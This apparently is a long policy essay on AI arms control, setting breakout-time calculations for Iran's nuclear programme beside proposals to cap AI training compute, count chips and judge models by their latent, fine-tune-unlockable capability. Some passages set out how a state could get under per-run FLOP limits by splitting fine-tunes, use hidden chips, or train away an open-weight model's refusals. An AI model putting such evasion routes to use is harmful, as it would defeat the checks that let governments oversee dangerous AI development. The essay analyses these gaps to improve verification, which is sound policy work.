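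Scher and colleagues defend the 10^22 FLOP threshold partly by arguing that models trained at that scale have so far seemed harmless. This is a good argument for models trained from scratch but a much weaker one for existing models, because training gpt-oss-120b with another 10^22 FLOP produces a model that can do everything it could already do, plus whatever the new training unlocks.

The draft also sets its limits for each run, and its article on training has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. The owner of 16 H100s could give an existing model eleven rounds of 9 × 10^21 FLOP each, about 10^23 in all, in 73 days without needing approval for any of them. A state that did this deliberately might break the draft's general promise not to advance towards superintelligence, but it could argue that no run had needed approval. The EU's guidelines and California's SB 53 avoid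 this problem when a model's own developer does the further training, because they count the total compute across runs.

The draft responds to more efficient fine-tuning mainly by restricting research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 9 × 10^22 FLOP today would take 10^22 in two years. They worry especially about a discovery that makes much better use of fine-tuning, since it could come with little warning. The draft would ban or monitor research into more efficient training, and the head of the technical body could lower the thresholds for thirty days in an emergency. These measures might keep small fine-tunes from becoming more powerful, but they don't address methods that researchers have already published.

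Scher and colleagues also want the treaty in force before anyone trains a dangerous model. If a model can already do serious harm, they argue, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they train it. The same reasoning applies to a model that is one small fine-tune away from doing harm. A FLOP limit does not measure capability, so it does not show whether any existing model is that close.

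### How Plan A counts chips

A plan published in July 2026 relies much more on knowing where the chips are. *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, describes "Plan A", a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The same research group wrote the earlier scenario *AI 2027*.

Plan A would count existing and new chips differently, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario. Investigators would find existing chips by looking for large data centres and following manufacturers' sales records, and the project estimates that they could locate 98.5% of them. For new chips, inspectors at the few factories able to make them would ensure that every chip went to a licensed customer. Both kinds would end up in data centres that the other side could audit.

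The remaining 1.5% is an allowance for cheating. Plan A assumes that a state has hidden these chips and is using them to train the most dangerous AI it can. The allowance serves the same purpose in a chip count as a safety margin in a capability test.

A hidden project could still have many chips: in one version of the scenario, it has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. On the assumptions of the worked example, 500,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in 34 minutes, so an absolute cap at that level would be useless against them. Plan A depends instead on the hidden project having far less compute than the declared projects, so that it takes many years to become dangerous.

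This count excludes home computers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that a government would need 5–10% of the world's computers for a dangerous project and could not gather that many in secret. If consumer chip production seemed likely to roughly double, Plan A suggests tradable limits on the number of chips, a redesign that prevents them from training AI, or both. The redesign would be another lock, and its value would depend on whether it was in the circuits or the software.

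For data centres that should only run finished models, Plan A would physically remove the fast network between groups of chips. It would also keep a list of approved models and compare samples of a data centre's output with what those models produce. This deals with small fine-tunes better than a FLOP limit does, because any fine-tune, even one using only 10^19 FLOP, produces a model that is not on the list, and running that model at an audited site is a violation.

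However, the list applies only where auditors can look. A fine-tune needs so few chips that the hidden 1.5% could supply it many thousands of times over, and so could any small cluster that the investigators missed. The argument that a hidden project would need many years applies to building a dangerous AI from scratch with little compute. It is much less reassuring if the project can start from a strong model with published or stolen weights, because the large training run is already done.

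## How is breakout time estimated, and can it be estimated for AI?

Breakout time is how long a hidden AI project would need to reach a forbidden capability, and other states can stop the project only if they notice it and act within that time. Governments have the most experience estimating breakout time for Iran's nuclear programme. The calculation there is little more than a division, and inspectors could once count most of the inputs. Researchers have begun to apply the idea to AI, but they have to assume nearly all the inputs. The breakout time for a small fine-tune is probably days or weeks, less than most inspections would take.

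### The Iranian calculation

By Iran's breakout time, analysts usually mean the time it would take to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90% uranium-235. Natural uranium contains 0.7%, and almost all the rest is the heavier uranium-238. Fuel for power reactors typically contains less than 5% uranium-235. Iran raises the share by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges, which is called enrichment.

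The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, defines enough material as a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount with which a state might be able to make a bomb. For weapons-grade uranium, this is about 27 kg, according to *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, a Washington Institute fact sheet by Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA inspections.

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units:

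S = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and starting material, and p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in each. Turning natural uranium into 27 kg at 90%, with 0.35% left in the waste, takes about 4,900 units. The Washington Institute uses 5,000. If Iran runs N centrifuges and each does e units of work a year, the breakout time in months is

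t = 12 × S / (N × e)

Shortly before its 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers, Iran had about 9,000 working first-generation (IR-1) centrifuges. At one unit a year each, they would have needed 12 × 5,000 / 9,000 = 6.7 months. The deal let Iran use 5,060 centrifuges for enrichment, which would have needed 11.9 months.

Both figures assume that Iran starts with natural uranium. Starting with partly enriched uranium takes much less time, because the early stages require most of the work. Natural uranium has about 140 other atoms for every atom of uranium-235. Enrichment to 3.5% reduces that number to about 28, and enrichment to 20% reduces it to four. Reaching 20% takes about 90% of the effort of reaching weapons grade, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020). By the formula, a state that already has 60% enriched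 uranium needs only about 60 more units for a bomb's worth, if the leftover uranium is still 20% enriched.

Breakout time also depends on the type of centrifuge. IR-1s have averaged between 0.75 and 1 unit a year. The newer IR-2m is rated at five units a year, so 1,000 of them count as 5,000 IR-1s.

| IR-1 centrifuges | Work per machine a year | Starting material | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
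| 9,000 | 1 unit | Natural uranium | 6.7 months |
| 9,000 | 0.75 units | Natural uranium | 8.9 months |
| 9,000 | 1 unit | Iran's stock at 3.5% before the deal | About 3 months (Washington Institute) |
| 18,000 | 1 unit | Natural uranium | 3.3 months |
| 18,000 | 1 unit | Iran's stock at 3.5% before the deal | 4–6 weeks (Washington Institute) |
| 5,060 | 1 unit | Natural uranium | 11.9 months |
| 5,060 | 1 unit | Uranium at 60% | Under 5 days |

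The calculated times leave out the work of rearranging the centrifuges for higher enrichment, which matters most when the answer is a few days.

### How the 2015 deal arrived at a year

American negotiators wanted a breakout time of at least a year to leave time for an international response. *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) cites this explanation from Jon Wolfsthal, who had worked for President Barack Obama's National Security Council.

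The Washington Institute divides that time into detection and action. If Iran broke the limits openly, the IAEA would notice within two weeks at worst, and its governing board would need another week or two to respond formally. If Iran tried to hide the violation, inspectors would depend on environmental samples. The first results would take at least two months, and a second round to confirm them would take at least another month. That leaves about nine months for diplomacy, sanctions or force if the breakout time is a year, and about four if it is seven months.

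Negotiators could trade centrifuges against uranium, because the fewer machines Iran ran, the more uranium it could keep for the same breakout time. In February 2015, FPRI, an American foreign policy think tank, cited a calculation that 6,000 IR-1 centrifuges with 500 kg of low-enriched uranium would give a breakout time of one year. The final deal was stricter on both counts, allowing 5,060 operating machines for ten years and 300 kg of uranium gas, enriched to no more than 3.67%, for 15 years. Iran's stock had been about 10,000 kg.

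By the formula, 300 kg of that gas represents roughly 860 units of work already done. If Iran used it in a breakout, the 11.9 months would fall to about ten. The estimate reaches a full year only if the machines average about 0.8 units, which is within the observed range, or if Iran would lose two months in preparation. The Washington Institute, whose own estimates for the expected deal were under a year, stressed that outsiders needed to know which assumptions the US government had used.

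Iran also kept about 13,000 centrifuges in storage, a clear case of latent capability, and critics wanted Iran to destroy them. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* replied that Iran had needed two years, from 2011 to 2013, to install about 11,000, and that inspectors would be very unlikely to miss an attempt to install 13,000 more. FPRI was less confident because North Korea had reversed similar measures faster than expected, and analysts could not find a way to disable Iran's centrifuges that would take more than six months to undo. Storage under seal probably gave early warning of a breakout, but relying on it for a full year of delay would have been risky.

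### The inspectors' own clocks

A breakout estimate covers the time until a state has enough enriched gas for a bomb. The IAEA separately estimates conversion times, which are how long it takes to turn nuclear material into a bomb's metal parts. It also sets detection goals for how soon inspectors should be able to discover that a significant quantity of nuclear material has gone missing.

| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
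|---|---|---|
| Metal: plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure compounds of these, such as oxide or enriched gas | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Conversion times assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, because a state planning a breakout would do the permitted and easily hidden work first.

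The goals determine how often inspections happen. For highly enriched uranium, the agency's guidelines call for a check every month, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. Even monthly checks can be too slow, because a state that took metal the day after an inspection could finish the parts within ten days, almost three weeks before the next inspection.

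### Objections to the estimates

To make a weapon from enriched uranium gas, Iran would have to turn the gas into metal, shape the metal, build explosives that compress it evenly and fit the device to a missile. In 2015 American intelligence thought these steps would take about a year, although Iran could do them while it enriched the uranium. Later estimates ranged from the "several months" that the top US general gave Congress in 2023 to two years in an Israeli assessment that leaked in 2020. A state would probably also want more than one untested bomb before provoking its enemies, which would take more uranium and time.

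Breakout time therefore understates how long a usable weapon would take. But enrichment is the hardest step and the easiest to watch. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* acknowledges that Iran could hide the later steps more easily. A government that waited for signs of those steps might see nothing until the bomb was ready, so it makes sense to time the stage that inspectors can see.

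Secret sites are a more serious problem, because the formula covers only the centrifuges that inspectors know about. According to the Congressional Research Service, American intelligence long thought that Iran would be more likely to use a hidden plant than a declared one. Other countries, including the Soviet Union, Iraq and Libya, have kept such programmes secret for long periods. To address this risk, the 2015 deal provided for more intrusive inspections, including visits to undeclared sites. Brookings also saw an advantage in letting Iran keep its old centrifuges as spares, because Iran would then have no legitimate reason to make new ones and any sign of production would point to a secret plant.

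Breakout times can also sound more exact than they are. In June 2020, estimates for Iran ranged from three to six months, because analysts disagreed about how well its advanced centrifuges worked and had to allow for uranium enriched to different levels. FPRI called the promise of a one-year breakout time "all but meaningless", arguing that Iran would choose Fordow, a plant deep under a mountain, where slow enrichment would be safe from bombing.

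The uncertainty matters less when negotiators use the formula to compare two versions of a deal. Halving the number of machines doubles the breakout time when starting from natural uranium, whatever each machine's output is. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that the concept had been useful for structuring the technical negotiations and for winning political support for the result. The political use probably encouraged people to treat a rough planning figure as a forecast.

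Breakout time measures ability, not intent, so a short one is a reason to watch a country closely but does not predict what it will do. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran gradually exceeded its limits, and by May 2025 American military intelligence thought it could make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in less than a week. But the Arms Control Association's *Iran’s Nuclear Program After the Strikes* found no evidence of an imminent move to build a weapon, and inspectors still had regular access.

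### Iran at the end of 2026

Nobody outside Iran now knows the values to put in the formula. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked again in February 2026. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% when the first attacks began. The agency could give no information on the stock's size, composition or whereabouts since then. It also did not know how many centrifuges Iran had, because in February 2021 it had lost access to the workshops that make them.

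The 2025 attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr in the quarter before the IAEA board's November meeting. Iran had declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, the day before the attacks. The agency still does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

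The US director of national intelligence told Congress in March that Iran had not resumed enrichment, and Iran's foreign minister said that the stock lay under rubble. If Iran recovered it, a small plant with 1,000 IR-1 centrifuges could, by the formula, turn about 47 kg of the 60% uranium into one bomb's worth in about three weeks. Most of the enrichment work has already gone into that uranium, much as the computing spent on a large training run has already gone into a model's weights.

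### A pause defined by breakout time

In September 2026, shortly before a planned meeting between the American and Chinese presidents, one proposal applied the logic of the Iran deal to AI by basing its limit on time. Governments would permit only models from which a skilled and well-funded team would still need at least two to three years to reach a gravely dangerous system. Under the proposal, an AI counts as dangerous if it can improve itself without people or if it enables biological attacks. Most other plans for a pause set the limit at today's best models, a dangerous capability or an amount of compute.

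The three-year target is longer than the one year used for Iran because the estimate for AI would be less reliable. The author wants to be confident of at least one real year, since governments and international bodies act slowly. If officials aimed for three years but had overestimated breakout time by a factor of three, they would still have one year, while the same error with a one-year target would leave them four months.

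As in the Iran deal, negotiators could trade one limit against another. Allowing a more capable model but fewer chips might give the same breakout time as allowing a weaker model and more chips. The limits would also change with circumstances. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the authority could withdraw the best permitted model and order its owner to delete the weights. If someone published a model above the limit, the authority could reduce the number of chips anyone may hold.

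The proposal names a target but gives no method for calculating whether a given model meets it, so it has no counterpart to the IAEA's 27 kg or the formula for separative work. Its author also believes that self-improving AI may be only one to two years away, which means today's best models would already fail to meet the target. The author accepts this and suggests deleting several of them, including OpenAI's GPT-6. The plan would therefore reverse recent progress as well as pause further progress, and governments would find that much harder to accept than a pause alone.

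### Gan's model of a pause

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) addresses part of the missing calculation. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models two countries that both stop improving their AI when one is six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader has until the follower catches up to notice and restart its own programme.

The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's methods. In the simplest version, with constant research speed, it catches up with a halted leader after

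T = ln(1 + δG / a) / δ

G is the capability gap between the leader and the follower, a is the progress the follower makes each month through its own research, and δ is the share of the gap it closes each month by learning from the leader. The follower slows down as the gap narrows because there is less left to copy. If copying supplies about 80% of its progress at the start, a six-month lag takes 12 months to close.

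During the pause, both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and research capacity therefore doubles every year. The gap in capability stays the same, but a secret programme that starts later has more chips and closes the gap in less time.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time | Findings per month needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.0319 |
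| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.0445 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.0539 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.0667 |

An inspection system that takes ten months to detect cheating would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later, when the follower needs only 8.61 months.

The last column comes from a model of each country's incentives. Gan treats detection as a matter of chance, with monitoring that would on average produce m findings a month against a cheater. If the window for a response is w months, the chance of catching a cheater in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Gan gives each outcome a value for each country: 3.2 for cheating without a response, 2.5 for keeping the agreement and 1.0 for an open race. Cheating stops being worthwhile when

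m ≥ ln((3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)) / w = 0.383 / w

Neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. At Gan's assumed cost, that pays for at most 0.0556 findings a month. Deterring cheating takes that many findings when the window is 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. After that, monitoring strong enough to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to either side.

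Deterrence in this sense is weak protection. At the start of the pause, it requires only a 32% chance of catching a cheater in time, so a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting the cheater's chance of success to 10% would take about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either country would pay for. Gan's result therefore concerns whether rational governments would keep an agreement, and does not show that the agreement would stop a government that misjudged its interests.

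Most of the model's inputs are assumptions. Gan takes the six-month lag and the initial 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and chooses the growth in compute, the cost of monitoring and the value of each outcome. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values that countries place on survival and on control of AI. The main example also fixes the response window at 12 months if the leader cheats. The model calculates how the follower's catch-up time shrinks from its assumed starting point.

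Changing the assumptions moves the date a long way:

- Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.
- If a country needs two months to restart its programme after an alarm, the date falls to month 10.9.
- If the leader's own window shrinks with growing compute in the same way, and 12 months of full-speed progress would give it a decisive lead, the date falls to month 12.4.
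- A follower with as much compute as the leader, making its own progress without copying, would catch up in 4.4 months. No agreement would then be possible at the baseline cost.
- If both countries commit to equal safety research and verify it, the agreement is worth more to them and lasts until month 25.5.

The trend is more convincing than the date. If a pause stops research but lets the stock of chips grow, warning time will keep shrinking. Under the same equations, freezing the stock of chips as well would hold the catch-up time at 12 months. If Gan's assumptions are even roughly right, Plan A's five-year pause would need such a freeze, much cheaper monitoring or faster responses.

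### Breakout time for a single model

Gan's calculation concerns whole national programmes. A limit on capability also needs an estimate for one permitted model that someone might alter. Its breakout time is the time to prepare the change, train the model and test that the change worked. An agreement that relies on warning needs

t_prepare + t_train + t_test > t_detect + t_respond

Suppose a state secretly wants to make a permitted model good at attacking computer systems. It spends three weeks gathering data and writing practice tasks, one week training on 16 H100s and one week testing, so its breakout time is five weeks. In a week, those chips can perform about 10^22 FLOP, the most that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow without approval.

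To estimate how long detection and response would take, suppose that inspectors visit every 30 days and need four weeks to test a suspicious model, and that governments then need two weeks to agree on a response. In the worst case, governments would act after more than ten weeks. Weekly visits would cut this to seven weeks. Even with an alarm on the first day, testing and agreeing on a response would take six weeks. These durations are illustrative, but testing a model properly does take weeks, and governments would be quick to agree in two.

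More chips make little difference to the breakout time. With 1,000 H100s, the training takes under three hours instead of a week, but the total falls only from five weeks to about four. In Iran, the number of centrifuges largely determined the breakout time, so limiting them lengthened it. For a small fine-tune, most of the time goes into preparation, which leaves little for an inspector to see.

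The preparation may also be legal. Collecting data and writing practice tasks don't violate a limit on training, so a state could finish this work years in advance. The IAEA estimates conversion times as if such preparation were already complete, and an AI estimate should follow the same convention. In the example, that leaves two weeks with 16 chips and about one week with 1,000.

The comparison with nuclear breakout works better for a new model that a state has to train from scratch on a large scale. The number of chips then matters, and a cap on them can add months to breakout time, as a cap on centrifuges did. For changes as cheap as the published fine-tunes, faster inspections would still come too late unless inspectors could recognise a forbidden change without a full capability test, for example by checking the model against a list of approved ones, as in Plan A.

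### Where the comparison with uranium fails

AI progress can speed itself up because AI systems help to write the code and run the experiments for their successors, whereas centrifuges work at the same speed however much uranium they have already enriched. In Gan's scenario, the leader goes from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field in 18 months, and reaches the halfway point after about 15 months. An inspector who saw it there and assumed a constant speed would expect another 15 months of warning but get only about three. For the same reason, inspectors could lose most of the breakout time through a small error in judging how close a permitted model is to the danger level.

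Knowledge spreads further in AI than in uranium enrichment. Iran learned a lot from running advanced centrifuges after 2019, and State Department officials concluded that a return to the deal's limits would no longer give a full year of breakout time. That experience mainly shortened Iran's own breakout time, whereas a newly published training method shortens it for everyone who has chips and a suitable model. In Gan's main example, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader's methods, and halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader would lengthen its catch-up time from 12 months to almost 15. The 81% comes from fitting Gan's model to the assumed lag and catch-up time, because nobody has measured how much real developers learn from one another.

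Uranium is also a physical stock that a state can give up. Under the 2015 deal, Iran could dilute its enriched uranium or ship it abroad, and inspectors could weigh what was left. Each bomb uses up its material, so 27 kg makes only one. Model weights, by contrast, can be copied in minutes on ordinary storage, and training a copy leaves the original intact for the next attempt. An inspector can watch a developer delete a model but cannot show that no other copy exists. Deleting weights therefore lengthens breakout time only if the owner has kept every copy under control, and even then the developer can start from the best model already published.

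## Should latent capability count at all?

The case for counting latent capability is strongest when the change that unlocks it is cheap, quick and hard to detect, as with a chip limited by software or an open-weight model trained to refuse. But a broad rule could cover nearly every strong model, and finding out what a closed model could be modified to do may require more access than its owner will give. Narrower rules address several of the objections, but none solves the problem of secrecy.

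### Three reasons to count it

If a limit applies only to systems as they stand, a developer can pass inspection with a weaker version and improve it afterwards. This matters only if the improvement is easy for someone who wants the forbidden capability. Removing refusals from an open-weight model is easy, and so is replacing the driver that slows down a chip. But OpenAI's further training barely raised gpt-oss's hacking scores, so the released model's score was a fair guide to that skill. Whether latent capability should count also depends on the limit's purpose. A consumer law, for example, might reasonably judge a chatbot only as the company offers it.

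Another reason is that the change may be finished before anyone can respond. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a deal in which one state promises not to arm, and another rewards it for complying and stops if it catches it arming. If neither state discounts the future much, their condition for the deal to hold becomes

τ ≥ (λ(G − S) − k) / ((1 − λ)S)

Here τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt to arm in a given period, and λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in that period. G is what the cheater gains by succeeding instead of being punished, S is what the two states together lose if the deal collapses, and k is the cost of the attempt.

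Suppose G is 3, S is 1, k is 0.05 and a period is one month. If an attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding each month, monitors need a 17% chance of catching it. If the cheater starts from a better position and has a 30% chance, monitors need a 79% chance. A cheater has such a position when a permitted model is one fine-tune from a forbidden capability. Counting latent capability would rule that model out, so weaker monitoring would be enough. This benefit disappears if monitors can already catch the change in time, or if the harm comes slowly enough for governments to respond after the fact.

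The third reason is that nobody can recall published or stolen weights. If a new training method later unlocks a dangerous skill, governments cannot correct a count that was too low. This matters only if the skill is still dangerous by then, and better defences or stronger models may have made it less important. The person who unlocks it may not intend harm. Wallace and colleagues point out that training a model in ordinary science or computer security can also improve its dangerous skills. An undercount of chips is easier to correct, because a government that learns of a broken lock can raise the count for chips whose location it already knows.

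### Would every strong model count?

The skills that make a general model useful for programming or biology research also make it a good starting point for misuse. A rule that counted every model someone could make dangerous would limit strong models in general.

Between the world wars, the great powers faced a similar choice. They limited large warships, which took years to build and were hard to hide, but never agreed on limits for air forces. Factories that made commercial aircraft could quickly switch to bombers, and British officials worried about "the narrow line between commercial and military aviation". Coe and Vaynman note that for land forces the powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. This would have been much easier to monitor, but far too costly for the civilian economy.

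Some of the burden of a broad AI rule would fall on people who cannot safely use a company's servers. Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, argues in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy) that dissidents need models they can run privately, because governments can demand user data from AI companies. He also says that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the assistants activists need. A broad rule would be most likely to cover the stronger models they want.

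The objection is less convincing if the rule counts only what a limited amount of effort could unlock. *Deep Ignorance* showed with its filtered models that the same effort unlocks much more in some models than in others, and such a rule can reflect that difference. It is unknown whether the rule would also distinguish the strongest closed models from one another.

Chips raise this problem only in borderline cases. Their full speeds differ and manufacturers publish them, so we can still distinguish strong chips from weak ones if we count each at full speed. A rule that covered every processor capable of helping with training would include home computers, so Plan A leaves them out.

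### Would developers stop building safeguards?

If a capability limit counts a model with refusals and filters the same as one without them, a developer gains nothing under the limit by adding them. Lowenthal noted in 1982 that missile counting had this problem, because counting a half-empty missile as full gave its owner a reason to fill it. Counting every locked chip as if it ran at full speed would likewise give manufacturers less reason to design better locks.

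Developers have other reasons to use safeguards, including the law, their customers and the risk of lawsuits. These reasons matter less under a treaty, because the developer's own government may want the forbidden capability.

Safeguards also differ in how much credit they deserve. Refusals in an open-weight model last only until someone trains them away, so they are weak grounds for lowering the model's assessed capability. In a closed model, filters and customer checks can stop a lot of misuse, but they do not restrain the developer or a thief who has copied the weights. A law can use the unlocked capability to decide how securely a developer must store a model, and consider safeguards when deciding who may use it. The EU already does something similar, since safeguards do not exempt a model from its systemic-risk rules but do count when a company assesses the risk.

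### Where would the counting stop?

The phrase "could be unlocked" doesn't rule out any capability unless it comes with a reference budget for the unlocking. Any budget would be somewhat arbitrary, but so is the 10^25 FLOP threshold that lawmakers already use.

The harder problem is that a fixed budget yields more every year. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Scher and colleagues cite, it would yield nine times as much after two years. A model under the limit in 2026 could exceed it in 2028 even if nobody changed the model. A chip's count does not change this way, because its circuits set its maximum speed.

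### Testing can create the forbidden version

OpenAI had to build a more dangerous version of gpt-oss to learn how dangerous the model could become. Wallace and colleagues kept that version's weights private and described their method only in outline. They judged that the benefits of openness about the process outweighed the help it might give attackers. That seems reasonable for one company working on its own computers. It would be riskier for a treaty to require many laboratories to build such models regularly, because each laboratory would then have a dangerous model that someone might steal.

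Testers can lower the risk by working on isolated computers and deleting the altered model afterwards. They can also use harmless stand-in tasks, as OpenAI did for most of its biology tests, although these measure the danger less directly. Testing an open-weight model that is already public adds little risk, since attackers can do the same training themselves. Chip tests carry another risk, because an engineer who breaks the lock on one chip may have found a method that works on every chip of that type.

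### The secrets that inspection would reveal

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare mainly because inspection has to meet two conflicting requirements. It must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the other side gains a military advantage and prefers to exploit it.

Iraq is their clearest example of failure. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The sites they wanted to see included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office in charge of his personal security, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. The 1987 INF Treaty, by contrast, succeeded partly because the United States devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type, without revealing the technical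 details of other missiles.

How hard a ban is to verify also depends on the physical nature of the restricted activity. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons with a ban on turning it into bombs. Production takes a few large plants that work slowly. Bomb-making is quick, needs little space and can pass for ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors would have to search many military bases. Large data centres of AI chips resemble the production plants, while a small fine-tune resembles bomb-making.

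Counting latent capability makes chips easier to verify and closed models harder. If every chip of a type counts at full speed, inspectors only have to identify and count the chips. They would need to examine the firmware only if an owner wanted a chip to count for less because a firmware lock slows it down. Inspectors could test a closed model's present abilities through the interface that customers use, but they would have to train the model to learn what a fine-tune would add. The developer would fear that its weights might leak, and a government might fear exposing a model that its armed forces use. These concerns don't apply to open-weight models, which anyone can fine-tune and test.

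Counting a closed model by its training compute would require less access, but would be a much weaker guide to what the model could do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that arms inspectors relied on physical measurements that experts could check against objective standards. No comparable measurement exists for detecting harmful outcomes from AI in advance. A neutral inspector could test the model and report only the result, but both sides would have to trust that inspector. Iraq had reason to distrust inspectors because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams.

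### When military and civilian uses look alike

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's 2023 argument to AI. They classify technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how deeply the technology is built into a country's armed forces and economy. Inspectors need to see more when the uses look alike, and they learn more about unrelated matters when the technology is deeply built in.

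Nuclear plants pose only one of these difficulties. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, but inspecting the plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft, so states have accepted detailed inspections. General-purpose AI poses both difficulties, so *The Manhattan Trap* expects attempts to control AI in general to fail. It is more hopeful about controlling the development of superintelligence, because such a project would need the very largest data centres and states could keep it apart from the chips that their armed forces use. The paper acknowledges that this could change if developers learn to spread training across many sites or to train with much less computing.

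Small fine-tunes would undermine this approach because they need few chips and inspectors could rarely tell their purpose from the training. A laboratory that trains a model on virology for vaccine research does much the same thing as one that wants a weapon. If the original model is counted at its unlocked level, inspectors don't have to tell the two apart, but the rule would also restrict the vaccine laboratory. With chips, the similar difficulty is telling whether a data centre is training models or serving users, and counting the chips at full speed covers both.

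Verification does not have to be perfect. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a race to superintelligence would be so dangerous that states would prefer mutual restraint even if they might miss some cheating. In Coe and Vaynman's formula, S is larger when a race would be worse for the monitoring state. If S were 2 instead of 1, the required chance of detection in the earlier example would fall from 79% to 18%. The argument helps only if governments agree about the danger.

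### Positions taken in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI has supported considering latent capability before release. Wallace and colleagues criticised earlier open-weight releases for testing only the published version. They also put extra emphasis on how much a release would add to what attackers could already get, because a developer can do little after publishing the weights.

The argument over open weights sharpened in July 2026, when a group of companies signed a letter asking Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on downloadable models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, it appeared four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. OpenAI did not sign at first but soon joined, and Gladstein puts the eventual number of companies at more than 150.

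The signatories conceded that modified versions of open models are difficult to trace or reverse, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). But they argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. This argument against a ban is compatible with counting latent capability, if finding more of it leads only to more testing or a delayed release.

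A ban on Chinese models would not depend on latent capability, because an American model that was just as easy to make dangerous would remain legal. The ban would also do little about copies already in circulation. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints.

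China's government has not settled its position on open-weight models. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) reasons that Beijing could have stopped the release of models such as Kimi K3, so officials must not have seen an unacceptable risk. He thinks cyber threats to Chinese interests could change their minds.

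### What the middle positions solve

Three compromises would narrow a rule that counts latent capability. The rule could count only capabilities that someone could unlock within a set budget, give credit for changes that are hard to reverse, or treat open-weight and closed-weight models differently.

| Objection | Set budget | Credit for lasting changes | Different rules for open and closed weights |
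|---|---|---|---|
| Almost every strong model counts | Largely met if the budget is modest | Partly met | Partly met, since fewer closed models count |
| Safeguards earn nothing | Not met | Met for lasting safeguards | Met for closed models |
| No natural stopping point | Met, with regular updates | Not met | Not met |
| Testing creates the forbidden version | Not met | Worse, since testers must attack the safeguard | Met only for models already public |
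| Inspection exposes secrets | Not met | Worse for closed models and locked chips | Met for open models only |

Setting a budget for unlocking latent capability does the most to make counting it workable, but whether a capability counts then depends on the size of the budget. OpenAI assumed a budget of millions of dollars, which would be more than most criminals could afford and less than a state could spend.

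Credit for lasting changes should depend on how much capability stays out of reach after a serious attempt to restore it. The effort needed to restore it is a poor guide on its own. Halving some of gpt-oss's biology data had no clear effect on its skill, so Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers might gain little by putting the data back. If so, that is only because the change removed so little capability, and it would deserve no credit. Filtering out nearly all the material, as in *Deep Ignorance*, would deserve some credit against a small fine-tune, but much less if the model can search the web. Chips would earn a lower count only if they had permanently disconnected circuits. The disputes over American submarines and bombers suggest that the parties should agree on what counts as lasting before anyone makes the change.

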